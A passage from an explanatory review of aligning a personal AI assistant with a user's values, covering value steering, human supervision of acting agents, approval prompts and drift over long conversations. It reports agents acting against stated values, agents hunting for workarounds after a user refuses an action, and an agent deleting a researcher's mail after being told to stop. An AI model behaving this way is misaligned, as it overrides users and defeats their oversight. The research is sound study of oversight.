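Poole and Jahanbakhsh say selected values work better than the full profile because the selection focuses on what the request involves. In a further test, they removed the instruction to play down low-priority values, and the correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.295, about the same as with the full profile. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different numbers of replies, but it suggests that naming Mara's two targets helps mainly when the model is also told what to put second, in this case her career.

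How much the more complex channels help depends on the model. On Qwen3 8B, putting selected values in the prompt alone gave a correlation of 0.541, and adapters raised this only to 0.593. Activation vectors added almost nothing and reduced logical quality from 3.49 to 2.74, although the researchers tuned them less carefully for this model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where the researchers could use only prompts, the correlation was 0.354 with selected values and 0.214 with the full profile. A developer would do well to start with the prompt and add an adapter only if tests on the chosen model show a clear gain.

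All of these scenarios were synthetic and built around a conflict. To see how often such conflicts arise in practice, the researchers examined 10,000 opening messages from real chatbot conversations. Only 92 asked for personal advice, and 23 of those contained a clear conflict between values. They didn't count conflicts in other kinds of request, such as bookings, so these figures are weak evidence of how often Mara's assistant would need the method.

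### What an automatic judge can establish

A language model rated both the values and the logic in these replies, so the results depend on how closely its ratings agree with people's. Poole and Jahanbakhsh checked this agreement in two studies.

In the first, 51 people rated how strongly replies expressed particular values, using the same six-point scale. The average rating for the targeted values rose from 4.44 for unpersonalised replies to 4.62 for replies written with selected values in the prompt, a gain of 0.19 before rounding. Ratings of other values hardly changed, so the steering affected the intended values. But a reader comparing two such replies would often struggle to notice a difference of that size. The unpersonalised replies already expressed the targeted values fairly strongly, which left less room for improvement.

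This study covered only prompting, so there is no direct human check on the values expressed for vectors and adapters, where the correlations were much higher. Across individual ratings, the judge's scores correlated at 0.48 with people's. Such a judge can be useful for comparing two methods over thousands of replies, because random errors largely cancel out, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular reply suits Mara.

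Averaging doesn't remove errors that the judge makes consistently. The system and the test also rely on the same kind of relevance labelling, which picks the system's targets and determines which values count towards the score. If the labeller missed that a request affected Mara's father, the system wouldn't steer towards caring, and the test wouldn't penalise the reply for leaving it out. Even a perfect judge would show only that the reply matches Mara's profile, not that the advice helps her.

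In the second study, 52 people rated the logic of the replies. Their average rating was 4.10 for the ordinary model and 3.88 for adapters with selected values, while the judge's averages for the same replies were 3.97 and 3.41. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the judge partly penalises values it doesn't share. It was instructed not to, but it still scored replies targeting self-interested values lower, even when the system used only a prompt.

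That explanation is plausible but incomplete. People agreed very little with one another about logic, scoring 0.10 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means full agreement. The judge's agreement with people was higher but still low, at 0.21. Some replies were also muddled. In the residency example, the reply written with vectors and a prompt warned that staying with the residency might mean missing a chance to create something impactful, then recommended the residency.

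### Uneven results across values

Steering worked less well for people who put self-enhancement first, meaning achievement, status or control over people and resources. The table groups users by their highest value and gives the rank correlation for three of the methods.

| User's highest value | No personalisation | Selected values in the prompt | Adapters and selected values | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
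| Universalism–nature | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Benevolence–caring | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Achievement | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Power–dominance | −0.04 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Power–resources | −0.04 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Poole and Jahanbakhsh conjecture that ordinary training makes models caring and cautious, so steering them towards self-interest works against their defaults. The last column shows that people who put power first gained more than people who put nature or caring first, but ended lower because they started lower. This complicates the description of self-interested values as the hardest to steer, although people who put achievement first both started low and gained less.

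Other researchers' findings are consistent with the conjecture. Rakshit and colleagues found that when GPT-4o reasoned before giving advice, it often considered power, achievement and stimulation but left them out of the reply. It was more likely to keep security and universalism. They too suspect that the cause is the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In the multiple-choice test by Huang and colleagues, achievement also showed the largest drop between recognising a value and adopting it.

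But results were about as poor for people who put personal security first as for those who put dominance first. The personal security group reached only 0.42 with adapters and selected values. Personal security should be easy for a cautious model to express, so caution can't be the whole explanation. A direct test would steer the same model towards these values before and after its assistant training, but none of these studies reports one for individual values. Developers who report only an average across users would hide this problem from the people it affects.

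### From text to actions

If an agent only advises Mara about a flight, she still makes the decision, but if it books the flight for her, the booking itself may or may not reflect her values. Most of the evidence on steering, however, concerns text. In Huang and colleagues' work, models chose between described actions but did not carry any of them out.

The study of web agents by Gebreegziabher and colleagues comes closest to testing real agent behaviour. It found that discounts and advertisements often overrode the stated values. The researchers analysed what the agents clicked in 427 completed runs. The prompt contained a value in 220 runs, a concrete preference such as vegan food in 152, and neither in 55.

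Stated values changed the agent's actions as well as the result. For example, an agent told to value tradition might look for family-owned cafés, while one told to save money might go straight to the discount filter. The researchers compared runs by their pairs of consecutive actions, such as a search followed by a filter. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, runs with the same stated value or preference averaged 0.17, and runs with different ones averaged 0.08. Both numbers are low because the tasks and sites varied, but the difference was statistically significant.

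The agents stopped searching much sooner on pages with discount and bestseller badges. With a value in the prompt, GPT-4o averaged 2.6 steps on tasks with badges and 5.9 on tasks without them, while Claude Opus 4 averaged 3.4 and 6.4. Only six of the 14 tasks had badges, so some of this difference may come from the tasks themselves, although it remained after the researchers controlled for the type of task. Runs whose actions fitted the stated value took about 1.8 more steps than runs whose actions contradicted it. Longer searches may help agents find suitable options, or agents may search longer on sites where suitable options are easier to recognise.

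Sometimes an agent explained the value correctly and then acted on something else. One planned to find a long-established café for a user who valued tradition, but filtered for ratings above four stars and took the first result. Agents told to be frugal picked the first headphones with a discount badge even when comparable ones without a badge cost less. Mara's assistant could similarly pick a discounted flight and describe it as a sensible choice for the climate, which would make the mistake harder for her to spot.

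These experiments used older agents, one value at a time and a fixed set of badges. They don't show how an agent would handle a profile like Mara's, in which caring and nature can favour different tickets. A better test would give the same agent several real people's profiles, let it choose among the same options, and ask each person which ticket they would have wanted.

Until someone runs such a test, it seems safer to check the chosen action than to rely on the reasoning behind it. Rakshit and colleagues found this for advice, using agents that compared GPT-4o's finished reply with its stated values and rewrote the reply where the two differed. Up to two rewrites raised the match from 0.451 to 0.577, whereas repairing the reasoning and generating a new reply raised it only from 0.432 to 0.444. The agents that guided the rewriting used the same scoring method as the final test, which probably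 inflated the gain. But human raters who didn't know which reply was which also preferred the rewritten version about two thirds of the time, excluding ties. Power, one of the values, remained difficult to restore even after rewriting.

For a booking, the equivalent check would come after the agent has chosen a ticket and before it pays. A separate module could receive the selected values, the chosen ticket and the alternatives, but not the agent's explanation. If the ticket was a discounted flight and the alternatives included a train that suited both Mara and her father, the module could send the agent back to compare them. The module would need the actual emissions, journey times and prices, because an "eco" badge could mislead it as easily as it misled the agent.

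## Human supervision of an acting agent

Supervision is the user's power to approve, stop, inspect or undo what the agent does. A veto prevents an action even if the agent learns nothing from it, while a correction teaches the agent something it can use later. Suppose Mara's assistant has drafted an email telling her employer that she will miss a week of work for her sister's wedding. If she vetoes it, her employer never sees it. If she objects after the assistant has sent it, the assistant may write a better email next time, but her employer has already read this one.

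When Mara refuses an action, a single click can both block it and provide evidence of what she wants. But a veto is a form of authority, so it must block the action even when the agent's preference model predicts that she would approve.

### Five forms of supervision

| Form | When Mara uses it | What she can do | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | Before the first step | Change the route the agent will take | A good plan can go wrong in one step |
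| Approving an action | Just before the action | Refuse one payment or message | It covers only the actions the agent submits |
| Interrupting | While the agent works | Pause it or take over | She has to be watching |
| Inspecting or editing memory | At any time | Remove a wrong note | It doesn't change what the agent has already done |
| Undoing | Afterwards | Cancel a ticket | Nobody can make her employer forget a mail |

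*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source agent from Microsoft that supports most of these. It first shows the user a step-by-step plan, which she can edit before accepting. While it works, she can pause it or use its browser herself, for example to pick a different seat. It asks for approval before risky actions. Afterwards, she can save the plan to edit and reuse. This memory holds procedures but not personal preferences. For Mara to inspect a memory of her values, it must also be in a form she can read, as discussed earlier.

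### When to ask and when to act

An agent that submitted every action for approval would save Mara little work. The earlier rule for questions also applies to approvals, and it becomes simpler if Mara catches every mistake the agent shows her. The agent should then ask if

p × L > c

Here p is the probability that the action is wrong, L is the loss if it goes ahead, and c is again the loss from the interruption.

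Suppose an interruption takes two minutes of Mara's time. The assistant wants to buy a refundable train ticket that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and cancelling and rebooking would take six minutes. The expected loss is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 minutes, which is less than the interruption, so it should buy the ticket without asking. The mail to her employer has only a 5% chance of being wrong, but Mara would give up ten hours to avoid sending a bad one. The expected loss is 0.05 × 600 = 30 minutes, so the assistant should ask.

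As with questions, the rule fails if the agent underestimates its own errors. If the assistant put the chance of a bad mail at 0.2% instead of 5%, it would send the mail without asking.

Asking is worthwhile when the probability of a mistake is above c/L, which is one in three for the ticket and one in 300 for the mail. The assistant can probably tell that a ticket has less than a one-in-three chance of being wrong. To know that a mail has less than a one-in-300 chance, it would need the outcomes of many hundreds of similar mails. The assistant therefore needs the most accurate estimates for the actions that would do the most damage. It can also misjudge L. For example, if the train sells out before Mara notices the wrong date, she could miss the wedding even if she gets a refund.

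For the worst cases, designers can avoid estimating p by having the agent always ask before an irreversible action. Mozannar and colleagues labelled each type of action in Magentic-UI as always irreversible (such as uploading a file), possibly irreversible (clicking a button) or never irreversible (scrolling). The agent always asks before the first type and never before the last. For the middle type, a language model decides whether to ask. A good deal still depends on that model's judgment, because one click can open a timetable and another can pay for a ticket. Mozannar and colleagues also instructed the agent to ask the user for help only after its other attempts had failed. They settled on this through informal use, because they had no data on when an interruption would have been right.

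### Experiments on shared planning and approval

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether users improve an agent's work by editing its plan, supervising its actions or both. The study divided 248 people into four groups and gave each person six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights. Users who supervised actions could accept each one, comment on it or replace it. The table gives the percentage of correct results for three of the tasks and for all six combined.

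| Task | No involvement | Approves actions | Edits the plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades; the plan had a flaw | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Setting alarms; the plan was correct | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Trip to Japan; the plan was correct, but the agent often chose a bad itinerary | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| All six tasks | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

The flawed plan put both trades into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step. Users could fix this only by editing the plan. Approving actions helped with the trip to Japan because users could reject the itinerary. But users also spoiled good plans, and the overall differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

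Users had trouble telling good plans from bad ones. In the two groups that couldn't edit plans, 90% and 97% of participants trusted a flawed plan for booking a television repair. Taking part in planning and execution raised the mental effort people reported without making their trust more accurate. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, so users of current agents would probably have fewer errors to fix and more good plans that they could make worse.

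Small errors can lead to wrong results even when the user can watch everything the agent does. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed 12 employees of a large technology company using Magentic-UI. Adding a pizza to an online basket went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, and working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes went wrong in ten of 12. In six of those attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

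The participants also wanted options the agent didn't offer. When it asked for approval, some wanted to propose an alternative instead of accepting or refusing. Others wanted to return to the step with the error, change it and let the agent continue from there. Returning to a step this way would make undoing much more useful to Mara, who could change a trip's date without making the assistant search for hotels again.

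### Standing rules and wishes about interruptions

According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), commercial agents often make users choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they have little control over. Standing rules might avoid both. For example, a user could decide once that the agent must never delete mail and must always ask before spending money.

Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested user-set permission rules with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, and a second relied on an automatic reviewer. The third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting,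 and reading private information.

The group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than the group that approved everything, and 14.5 points fewer than the automatic reviewer. The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the setup time.

This was mainly because people put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then usually said yes. Users had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. Some of those approvals may have been reasonable, since an unrequested action can still be welcome, and the participants were not risking their own money or mail. The three designs also differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show which feature caused the result. It does suggest that writing rules will protect Mara only if she is willing to write "never"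 in some of them.

People also differ in how they want an agent to involve them. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) lists 14 such preferences, with 31 possible settings. For confirmations, a user may want to approve each action, approve related actions together, or let the agent proceed silently. Other preferences cover how much the agent explains, whether it asks its questions all at once, and whether it needs permission to try another tool after a failure.

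*PrefIx* gave four models a sample of a user's past interactions and told them to infer that user's wishes. The models' average score for matching those wishes rose from 3.28 to 3.88 on a five-point scale, and ratings of the general experience rose by 7.6%. GPT-4.1 played the users, and the same four models judged the results. Five volunteers checked a sample of the ratings and broadly agreed with them. The models that received the history also received different instructions, including a warning against unnecessary interaction, which may account for part of the gain. Because the researchers assigned the simulated users' preferences, the study can't show how many real people want each kind of confirmation.

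An agent should adapt to such wishes only up to a point. If Mara is impatient with questions, the assistant should ask about fewer tickets, but it shouldn't treat her impatience as permission to write to her employer.

### How people supervise deployed agents

The most detailed figures on real use come from one company and mostly from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code, a programming agent that at the time asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

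Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't prove that someone was checking the work. In about 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, while in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it.

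The same analysis covered nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Claude classified the actions, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Asking before every irreversible action would therefore produce eight prompts per thousand actions, which most people could manage. But nearly half the actions were in software engineering, and an assistant that sends mail and buys tickets would probably take irreversible actions more often.

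Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate doesn't show how many bad actions users let through. If 3% of the proposed actions are bad and users refuse exactly those, no bad action goes ahead. The approval rate would also be 97% if 20% were bad and users refused only 15% of the bad ones, but then 17% of all proposed actions would be bad and go ahead.

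Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, which suggests they object when they have something substantial to read. But plans may also be wrong more often than single commands, or people may reject a plan just to revise it.

A better way to measure attention is to include an action known to be bad. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than Mara would have with her own mail.

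These rates change the result of the ask-or-act rule, which assumed that Mara catches every mistake. If she catches 17%, asking about the mail to her employer saves an average of 0.17 × 30 = 5.1 minutes, which is still worth a two-minute interruption. If she catches 5%, it saves only 1.5 minutes, less than the interruption takes. Forty-nine trivial prompts about tickets could therefore make the one important prompt not worth sending. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes more generally that an agent which asks more often can be less safe, because each prompt uses up some of the reviewer's attention. In Yan's study, participants who had to review every action blocked more than those with fewer prompts, but 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

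Anthropic has made the automatic reviewer the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. The reviewer checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or outside the user's own environment. It could stop Mara's assistant from deleting her mail, but it would not stop the assistant from booking a flight she would have rejected in favour of the train, because the purchase is safe. Catching that would take a check against her values, like the one described in the previous section.

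Inattentive approvals can also mislead the modules that learn what Mara wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or haste instead of growing trust. If Mara approved proposals because she was tired, an assistant that treated each click as evidence of her preferences would wrongly learn that she likes whatever it proposes, and might then ask her even less often.

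### Whether a person in the loop guarantees alignment

Requiring Mara's approval keeps an agent's actions in line with her values only if she sees the relevant action, understands it, has time to judge it and can stop it. These conditions underlie the common reassurance that a person stays in the loop, which in her case means that the agent does nothing without her approval and she approves only what fits her values, so whatever it does fits her values.

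Mara may miss a harmful sequence because the step that completes it can be harmless by itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. Suppose Mara approves an email with an attachment called "travel dates". If the assistant copied her father's medical appointments into that file an hour earlier, the approval prompt would not show it. Approval also covers only the actions the agent proposes. If the assistant overlooks an invitation, it submits nothing for Mara to review.

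To supervise an agent, a user must be able to understand its approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some better prompts compare a file before and after the change, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in use show just a command on a single line.

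More explanation doesn't necessarily help people catch an agent's mistakes. In a second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to judge finished answers. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. Participants recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the process and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the tasks differed between the two displays.

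The researchers then combined that list with the full record of the agent's work and tested it on 12 new people. They found errors faster, but their overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, a difference too small to mean much with so few participants. When they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary display. A clear list of ticked requirements could make Mara more certain about a bad booking.

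Supervising an agent takes time, which conflicts with the reason for having one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes OpenAI's Operator, a web agent that asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, refuses some high-risk tasks, and requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email. Watching gives Mara a better chance of catching a mistake, but if she has to watch the assistant answer her mail, she might as well answer it herself. Most participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to leave the agent running and do something else.

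Finally, the user's veto has to stop the agent. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Her instructions were text for a language model, which can lose them from its context or fail to follow them. A separate program that held back every deletion until she approved it would not have depended on the model following her instructions.

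Even an enforced refusal may be too narrow. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* worked with agents that look for a workaround after the user denies a request. If Mara refuses a payment on one travel site, her assistant might try to buy the same flight on another, so her refusal should cover the purchase, not just the site. Delaying actions can also help: if her mail program held each outgoing message for ten minutes, she could stop one she had approved too quickly.

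Even if Mara could do all four things, the conclusion would not quite follow. Several people in the first Magentic-UI study changed their goals after seeing the agent's results, and some accepted small errors as good enough. Mara's approval shows only that she was willing to allow an action when the assistant asked, not that it served her considered interests.

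## Consistency over a long conversation

An assistant may give good advice in its first reply and different advice forty messages later, even though nothing about its user has changed. Mara could take that many messages to plan the trip to her sister's wedding, with searches, second thoughts and questions about other mail in between. The assistant has to keep to her values throughout, but notice when her values or the facts have changed.

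### Consistency and rigidity

An agent is consistent if it changes its choices when the user's values or the facts change, and keeps them otherwise. The number of turns, the phrasing of a question and the user's persistence are not reasons to change. An agent can fail through behaviour drift, when it starts to express different values during a conversation without a reason, or through rigidity, when it keeps an old choice after the reasons for it no longer apply.

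Suppose the assistant has recommended the flight because Mara's father can't sit through nine hours on a train. Only the messages on the left should make it reconsider.

| A reason to reconsider | No reason to reconsider |
|---|---|
| "Dad's new hip is great. He can sit all day." | Mara asks the same question again after 40 messages about other things. |
| "I've thought about it, and the climate matters more to me than comfort." | "The train's the nicer choice, isn't it?" |
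| "The airline has added a change with a long walk." | "Come on, just say the train's fine." |

If Mara writes "Book the train anyway", the assistant should book it, because the decision is hers. But if she asks which journey is easier on her father, it should still say the flight, because changing its answer to please her would be sycophancy.

A fair test of consistency needs both messages that give the agent a reason to change its recommendation and messages that don't, and the evaluator should report a separate score for each kind. Suppose 90 messages give no reason to change and 10 do. An agent that never changes its recommendation would score 90% overall, even though it fails every time the user's situation changes.

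### One conversation, turn by turn

Mara begins, "Plan the wedding trip for Dad and me. Suggest things, but don't book anything until I tell you to."

In her fourth message, the user tells the assistant to book the 7 a.m. flight. Its memory contains her earlier correction, "Nothing before nine when Dad's coming." The assistant should follow the new instruction, because the trip is hers and she may know something the note leaves out, such as that her father wants to arrive by lunch. She may also have forgotten the note, so the assistant should mention it before paying. If she confirms, it should store an exception for this trip and keep the note. If the flight costs more than her €500 limit, the assistant should still ask, because the limit is there to catch hasty purchases.

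In her ninth message, Mara asks how to get from the airport to the hotel. The memory module returns an old note that her father manages stairs, and the assistant suggests a metro station without a lift. Her message from May that he needs a step-free route should take priority because it describes his current condition. But a newer record isn't always a better guide, since "He managed the stairs today" may describe one good day. If the assistant can't tell which record still applies, it should ask her.

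By the twentieth message, the context is full of timetables and the steering has faded. When Mara asks whether to add two days of sightseeing, the assistant suggests a side trip by air, as it might to any user. Mara hasn't indicated that her values have changed, so the assistant should follow her profile rather than the direction of its recent replies.

Five messages later, Mara rejects a hotel, saying, "Not next to the station, Dad won't sleep." The feedback module stores "Mara avoids hotels near stations", and on her next work trip the assistant books a room far from her train. Her own words, including the reason, should take priority over the module's summary. The benchmark by Li and colleagues, which has users based on television characters, indexes each preference by context, attribute and time. With such an index, her correction would change the entry for hotel location on family trips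 but not the one for work trips. The assistant could still offer the preference as a guess when she travels with someone else who sleeps badly.

An error in one module can also make others fail. When the old note about stairs is in the prompt, the module that selects values may label caring as irrelevant to the question about the metro. A check that relies on that label will then approve the reply.

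Near the end of a long conversation, the agent's context window fills up, so the agent replaces the conversation with a summary. The summary leaves out the user's instruction "don't book anything until I tell you to", and the agent then books a hotel. The agent should still have followed the instruction, because the user never withdrew it.

### Steering over ten turns

*Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) tested how long steering lasts when the user pushes in the same direction or the opposite one. The assistants were Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, and Gemma 4 31B played the user. Five scenarios set self-direction against security, such as whether to leave a trip's itinerary open or arrange it in advance. Five others set universalism against power, such as whether to share information that gives one's own team an advantage. Each conversation lasted ten turns.

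The researchers compared four ways of steering the assistant:

- A system prompt, which is standing text placed before the conversation, told it to favour one value.
- An adaptive prompt added a check. Another model scored each reply from −2 to 2, and a negative score triggered a corrective instruction before the next reply.
- An activation vector shifted the model's internal activations by a fixed amount, as described earlier.
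- An adaptive vector changed its strength according to the model's current activations.

The adaptive vector used the formula

α′ = α × σ(−p)

Here α is the full strength, and p measures how far the activations already point towards the target. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The vector has 12% of full strength if p is 2, and 88% if p is −2.

The simulated user pushed either towards the same value as the steering or towards the opposing one. For comparison, the researchers also ran conversations where the user pushed but there was no steering, and conversations with neither. They ran each of the 570 combinations of model, scenario, method and condition five times.

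To score the replies, they trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates from a model's activations how strongly a text expresses each of the ten Schwartz values. The alignment score at turn t is

A_t = z_t(favoured value) − z_t(opposing value)

where each z is the probe's score in standard deviations above or below the average for its training texts. The favoured value is the one the model leans towards without steering. All three models favoured self-direction over security and universalism over power. If a reply scores 1.5 for self-direction and −0.4 for security, A is 1.9.

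The steering and the user pushed for opposing values in 48 cases. In 39 of them, the average score was positive, meaning that the model's favoured value prevailed. It made no systematic difference whether the assistant or the user had pushed for that value. But this count doesn't measure how far the replies moved. If steering lowered the average from 1.5 to 0.2, the model's favoured value would still count as prevailing, even though the steering had a large effect.

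Mara's assistant will usually face less opposition because it steers towards her own values. Steering Qwen or the smaller Llama towards a value added little when the simulated user was already pushing towards it. Conflict is more likely when Mara is tired and asks for whatever is cheapest, against her own ranking.

### What the averages hide

In one opposing case, a prompt steered Qwen towards self-direction while the user pushed for security. Its score was 2.10 on the first turn and between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second turn on. If the nine later scores were all 0.25, the average would be

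(2.10 + 9 × 0.25) / 10 = 0.435

The average of 0.435 doesn't show whether the steering lasted, because an assistant that scored 0.435 on every turn would have the same average. In the same test, the larger Llama's score fell from 1.13 to 0.40, while the smaller one's stayed between 0.55 and 0.83.

Fading steering doesn't explain all of Qwen's fall. Its score on this trade-off fell by 1.96 over the conversation with the prompt, but it also fell by 0.87 when nobody pushed or steered, and by 1.18 when only the user pushed for security. Qwen opened every conversation with strong support for self-direction and then moderated it.

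The next table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B when both the steering and the user pushed it towards the value it favoured less. A positive change means its replies moved back towards its favoured value between the first turn and the last. A language model rated coherence from 0 to 100.

| Method | Change, steering to power | Coherence | Change, steering to security | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
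| System prompt | 1.15 | 92.7 | 1.25 | 92.8 |
| Adaptive prompt | 0.18 | 92.9 | 1.04 | 93.1 |
| Activation vector | −0.13 | 84.8 | −0.48 | 28.5 |
| Adaptive vector | −0.11 | 93.0 | −0.37 | 74.1 |

With the system prompt, the replies moved towards power for three or four turns, but by the seventh they favoured universalism again. They remained as fluent as unsteered text, so a user would have little reason to suspect the change. This reversion matters most for people whose values differ from the model's defaults. Prompts didn't always fail this way, and on security Qwen didn't revert with any method.

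Activation vectors reverted less but sometimes made the model repeat itself until it reached the length limit. All three models deteriorated when steered towards security. On the other trade-off, Qwen deteriorated when steered towards power, and both Llama models did when steered towards universalism. Adaptively weakening the vector delayed the deterioration but did not prevent it.

The alignment scores are limited evidence because the probe that produced them is imprecise. On labelled texts, its scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.65 with the labels. It was trained on separate texts rather than conversations, and Liscio and colleagues did not compare its scores with human judgments. A falling score can mean that one value weakened, the other strengthened, or both. A looping reply may also keep a steady score because it repeats the same sentences, which would make vectors look more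 stable than they are. The evidence of collapse is stronger because a separate count of repeated sentences showed the same pattern.

### Whether drift keeps growing

A model's values can fade even when nobody argues against them. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) describes a test in which a prompt set a model's target value only on the first turn. As the model then answered 100 questionnaire items in random order, the prompt's effect gradually faded towards neutral. For benevolence, the effect faded slightly faster when the prompt had lowered the value than when it had raised it.

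*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews one explanation for drift, that the original prompt carries less weight as the rest of the context grows. A 200-word profile is a fifth of a 1,000-word context but a hundredth of a 20,000-word one. This comparison is rough, because a model doesn't necessarily weigh text by its share of the words. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites another finding, that models drift away from their usual assistant character along a particular direction in their activations. This happens especially in conversations with vulnerable users or about the model itself, so a conversation about planning a trip may carry less risk.

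Drift can level off as a conversation continues. In *Drift No More?* (2025), it did so in both rewriting tasks and simulated customer service, and reminders of the goal lowered the level. As a hypothetical example, if each turn adds 2 units of drift and the model corrects 20% of the total, drift stops growing at 10 units, where the gain and the correction are equal. If reminders raise the correction to 40%, it stops at 5 units. Stable drift may still be too much for the user, as when Qwen's score settled far below its starting point.

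### Preferences that change over months

An assistant also has to remain consistent between conversations. According to *PERMA* (2026), early tests of personalised memory treated the user's profile as fixed, whereas newer ones let preferences develop through events. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) analysed 1,554 records of how a user's interest in a category developed. In 77% of them, the user kept returning to the category, and in 13% the interest faded. A sudden burst of interest is harder to interpret. If Mara spends three weeks looking at formal shoes, she may just need a pair for the wedding.

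*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding of these tests. It is built from six-month histories of 360 simulated users, each about 4,300 turns long. In one example, a user who likes philosophical discussion becomes a chief executive and then wants direct advice, but never says that her preference has changed. The model has to choose among five replies. If a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old preference.

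All 25 models in the study were less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. They also chose the outdated reply more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly, and the difference was statistically significant for 23 of them. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% of the questions right, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores were low partly because the study kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the full history, which removed many questions on which a model's default answer would have been correct.

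Two of the newest models did no better when they received only the relevant conversations, so finding the right conversation was not the main difficulty. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 points. Retrieving selected turns lowered accuracy for every model, and using Mem0, a memory system, was only as accurate as providing the full history.

However, the test may make updating look more urgent than it is. To set the rate of change, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and had them rate six related preferences before and after planned events. Only 17.5% of 470 events changed two to five of the ratings by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Mara will probably still like trains after a promotion. If the assistant is really unsure, it can ask her, but a multiple-choice test gives no credit for asking.

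### How a summary can delete a rule

When a long conversation approaches the limit of the context window, many agents use compaction, in which a language model summarises the conversation and the agent continues from the summary. With a limit of 128,000 tokens and a trigger at 80%, this happens at 102,400 tokens. The agent loses any information that is neither in the summary nor stored elsewhere.

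Summaries don't grow in proportion to what they replace. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that when the input grew 48-fold, from 2,000 to 96,000 tokens, the summaries became only about three times longer, so each part of the input had about a sixteenth of the space. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that what remains depends on what the summarising model treats as important at that moment. "Father, 79, flying on Friday" helps the agent continue with its task, while "Don't book anything yet" only limits how it may continue, so the summary may be more likely to omit it.

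Compaction may explain the case that Yan described, in which an agent kept deleting a safety researcher's mail. The researcher, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, reported the incident in February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest messages to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, she wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. She had to run to her computer to stop the deletions. Ahmed's Fortune column *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (2026) gives the same account and adds that she had first tested the agent on a small "toy" inbox. Her diagnosis is plausible, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she hadn't fully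 worked out the cause.

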